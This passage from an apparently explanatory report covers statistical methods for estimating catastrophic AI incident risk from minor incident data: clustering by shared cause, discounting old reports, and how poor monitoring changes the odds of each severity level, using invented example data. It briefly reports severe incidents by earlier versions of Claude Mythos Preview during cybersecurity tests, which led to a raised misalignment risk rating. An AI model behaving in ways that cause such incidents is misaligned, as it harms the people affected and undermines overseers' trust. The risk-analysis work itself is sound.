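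To deal with shared causes, an analyst can record the model, operator and apparent cause of each incident, then treat incidents with the same cause as a cluster. This reduces the useful sample size to the number of separate causes. Sidhu and colleagues still list counting the harm that one model causes across many deployments as an open problem, so analysts can't rely on databases to have already grouped incidents this way.

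### New models and old reports

All the severe incidents that Anthropic described for Claude Mythos Preview involved earlier versions. Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response and considers the final version greatly improved, though not entirely free of the problem. A regression on those incidents would estimate the risk of versions that are no longer in use.

In that case the old reports were probably too pessimistic, but a new model can also be worse in ways that its predecessors' records don't show. Anthropic usually treats its experience with earlier models as evidence about the next one, but it gave this evidence less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists possible sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour as a limitation of its assessment.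 In September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

In the ordinal model, a new release could change every slope as well as the intercepts. A fused penalty compares boundaries within the existing data, so it cannot detect a change that has not yet produced any incidents.

The analyst can at least give older reports less weight. Suppose the invented reports arrived evenly over two years and a report loses half its weight every three months. The effective number of reports, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is then 36% of the original number. The 8,000 minor incidents count as about 2,900, which is still plenty, but the ten catastrophes count as only 3.6, and the relative error of their count rises from 32% to 53%. Discounting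 old reports makes the analyst depend even more on minor incidents, just when a new model may have changed how they relate to catastrophes.

### Factors that plausibly act at every severity

Some risk factors probably raise or lower the rates of minor and severe incidents together. An operator who skips testing, keeps no backups and ignores alerts is likely to have more small losses and more large ones. In all five cities in Waymo's data, its driverless cars had lower rates of both injury crashes and serious crashes than human drivers. The reductions ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco for injury crashes, and from 90% in Phoenix to 100% in three cities for serious crashes. There were so few serious crashes that the differences between cities in that category mean little.

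If poor monitoring has an effect in a consistent direction, an inspector knows that poorly monitored deployments deserve attention, but a forecast also requires the size of the effect. Suppose a loss keeps growing until someone notices the problem, and the chance of noticing is the same every hour. The time until discovery then follows an exponential distribution. The table shows two ways poor monitoring could change the overall shares in the invented data.

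| Monitoring | Moderate or worse | Severe or worse | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Discovery takes a fixed extra time | 40% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Discovery takes twice as long | 45% | 14% | 3.2% |

In the second row, the extra time is 0.69 times the average discovery time, or about seven hours if the average is ten. Every share doubles, so the multipliers for the odds are nearly equal, at 2.7, 2.0 and 2.0. A company whose staff always respond to alerts seven hours late would match this row, and a common slope would work well for it.

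In the third row, poor monitoring lengthens the slow discoveries most, and those are the ones that lead to catastrophes. It multiplies the odds of crossing the three boundaries by 3.2, 8.1 and 33. A common slope based on boundary 1 would have the right direction but understate the odds of a catastrophe tenfold. Fusing only the top two slopes helps most with this kind of failure. The 200 incidents beyond boundary 2 can show that the effect is growing, and using the multiplier of 8.1 for catastrophes would reduce the error from tenfold to fourfold.
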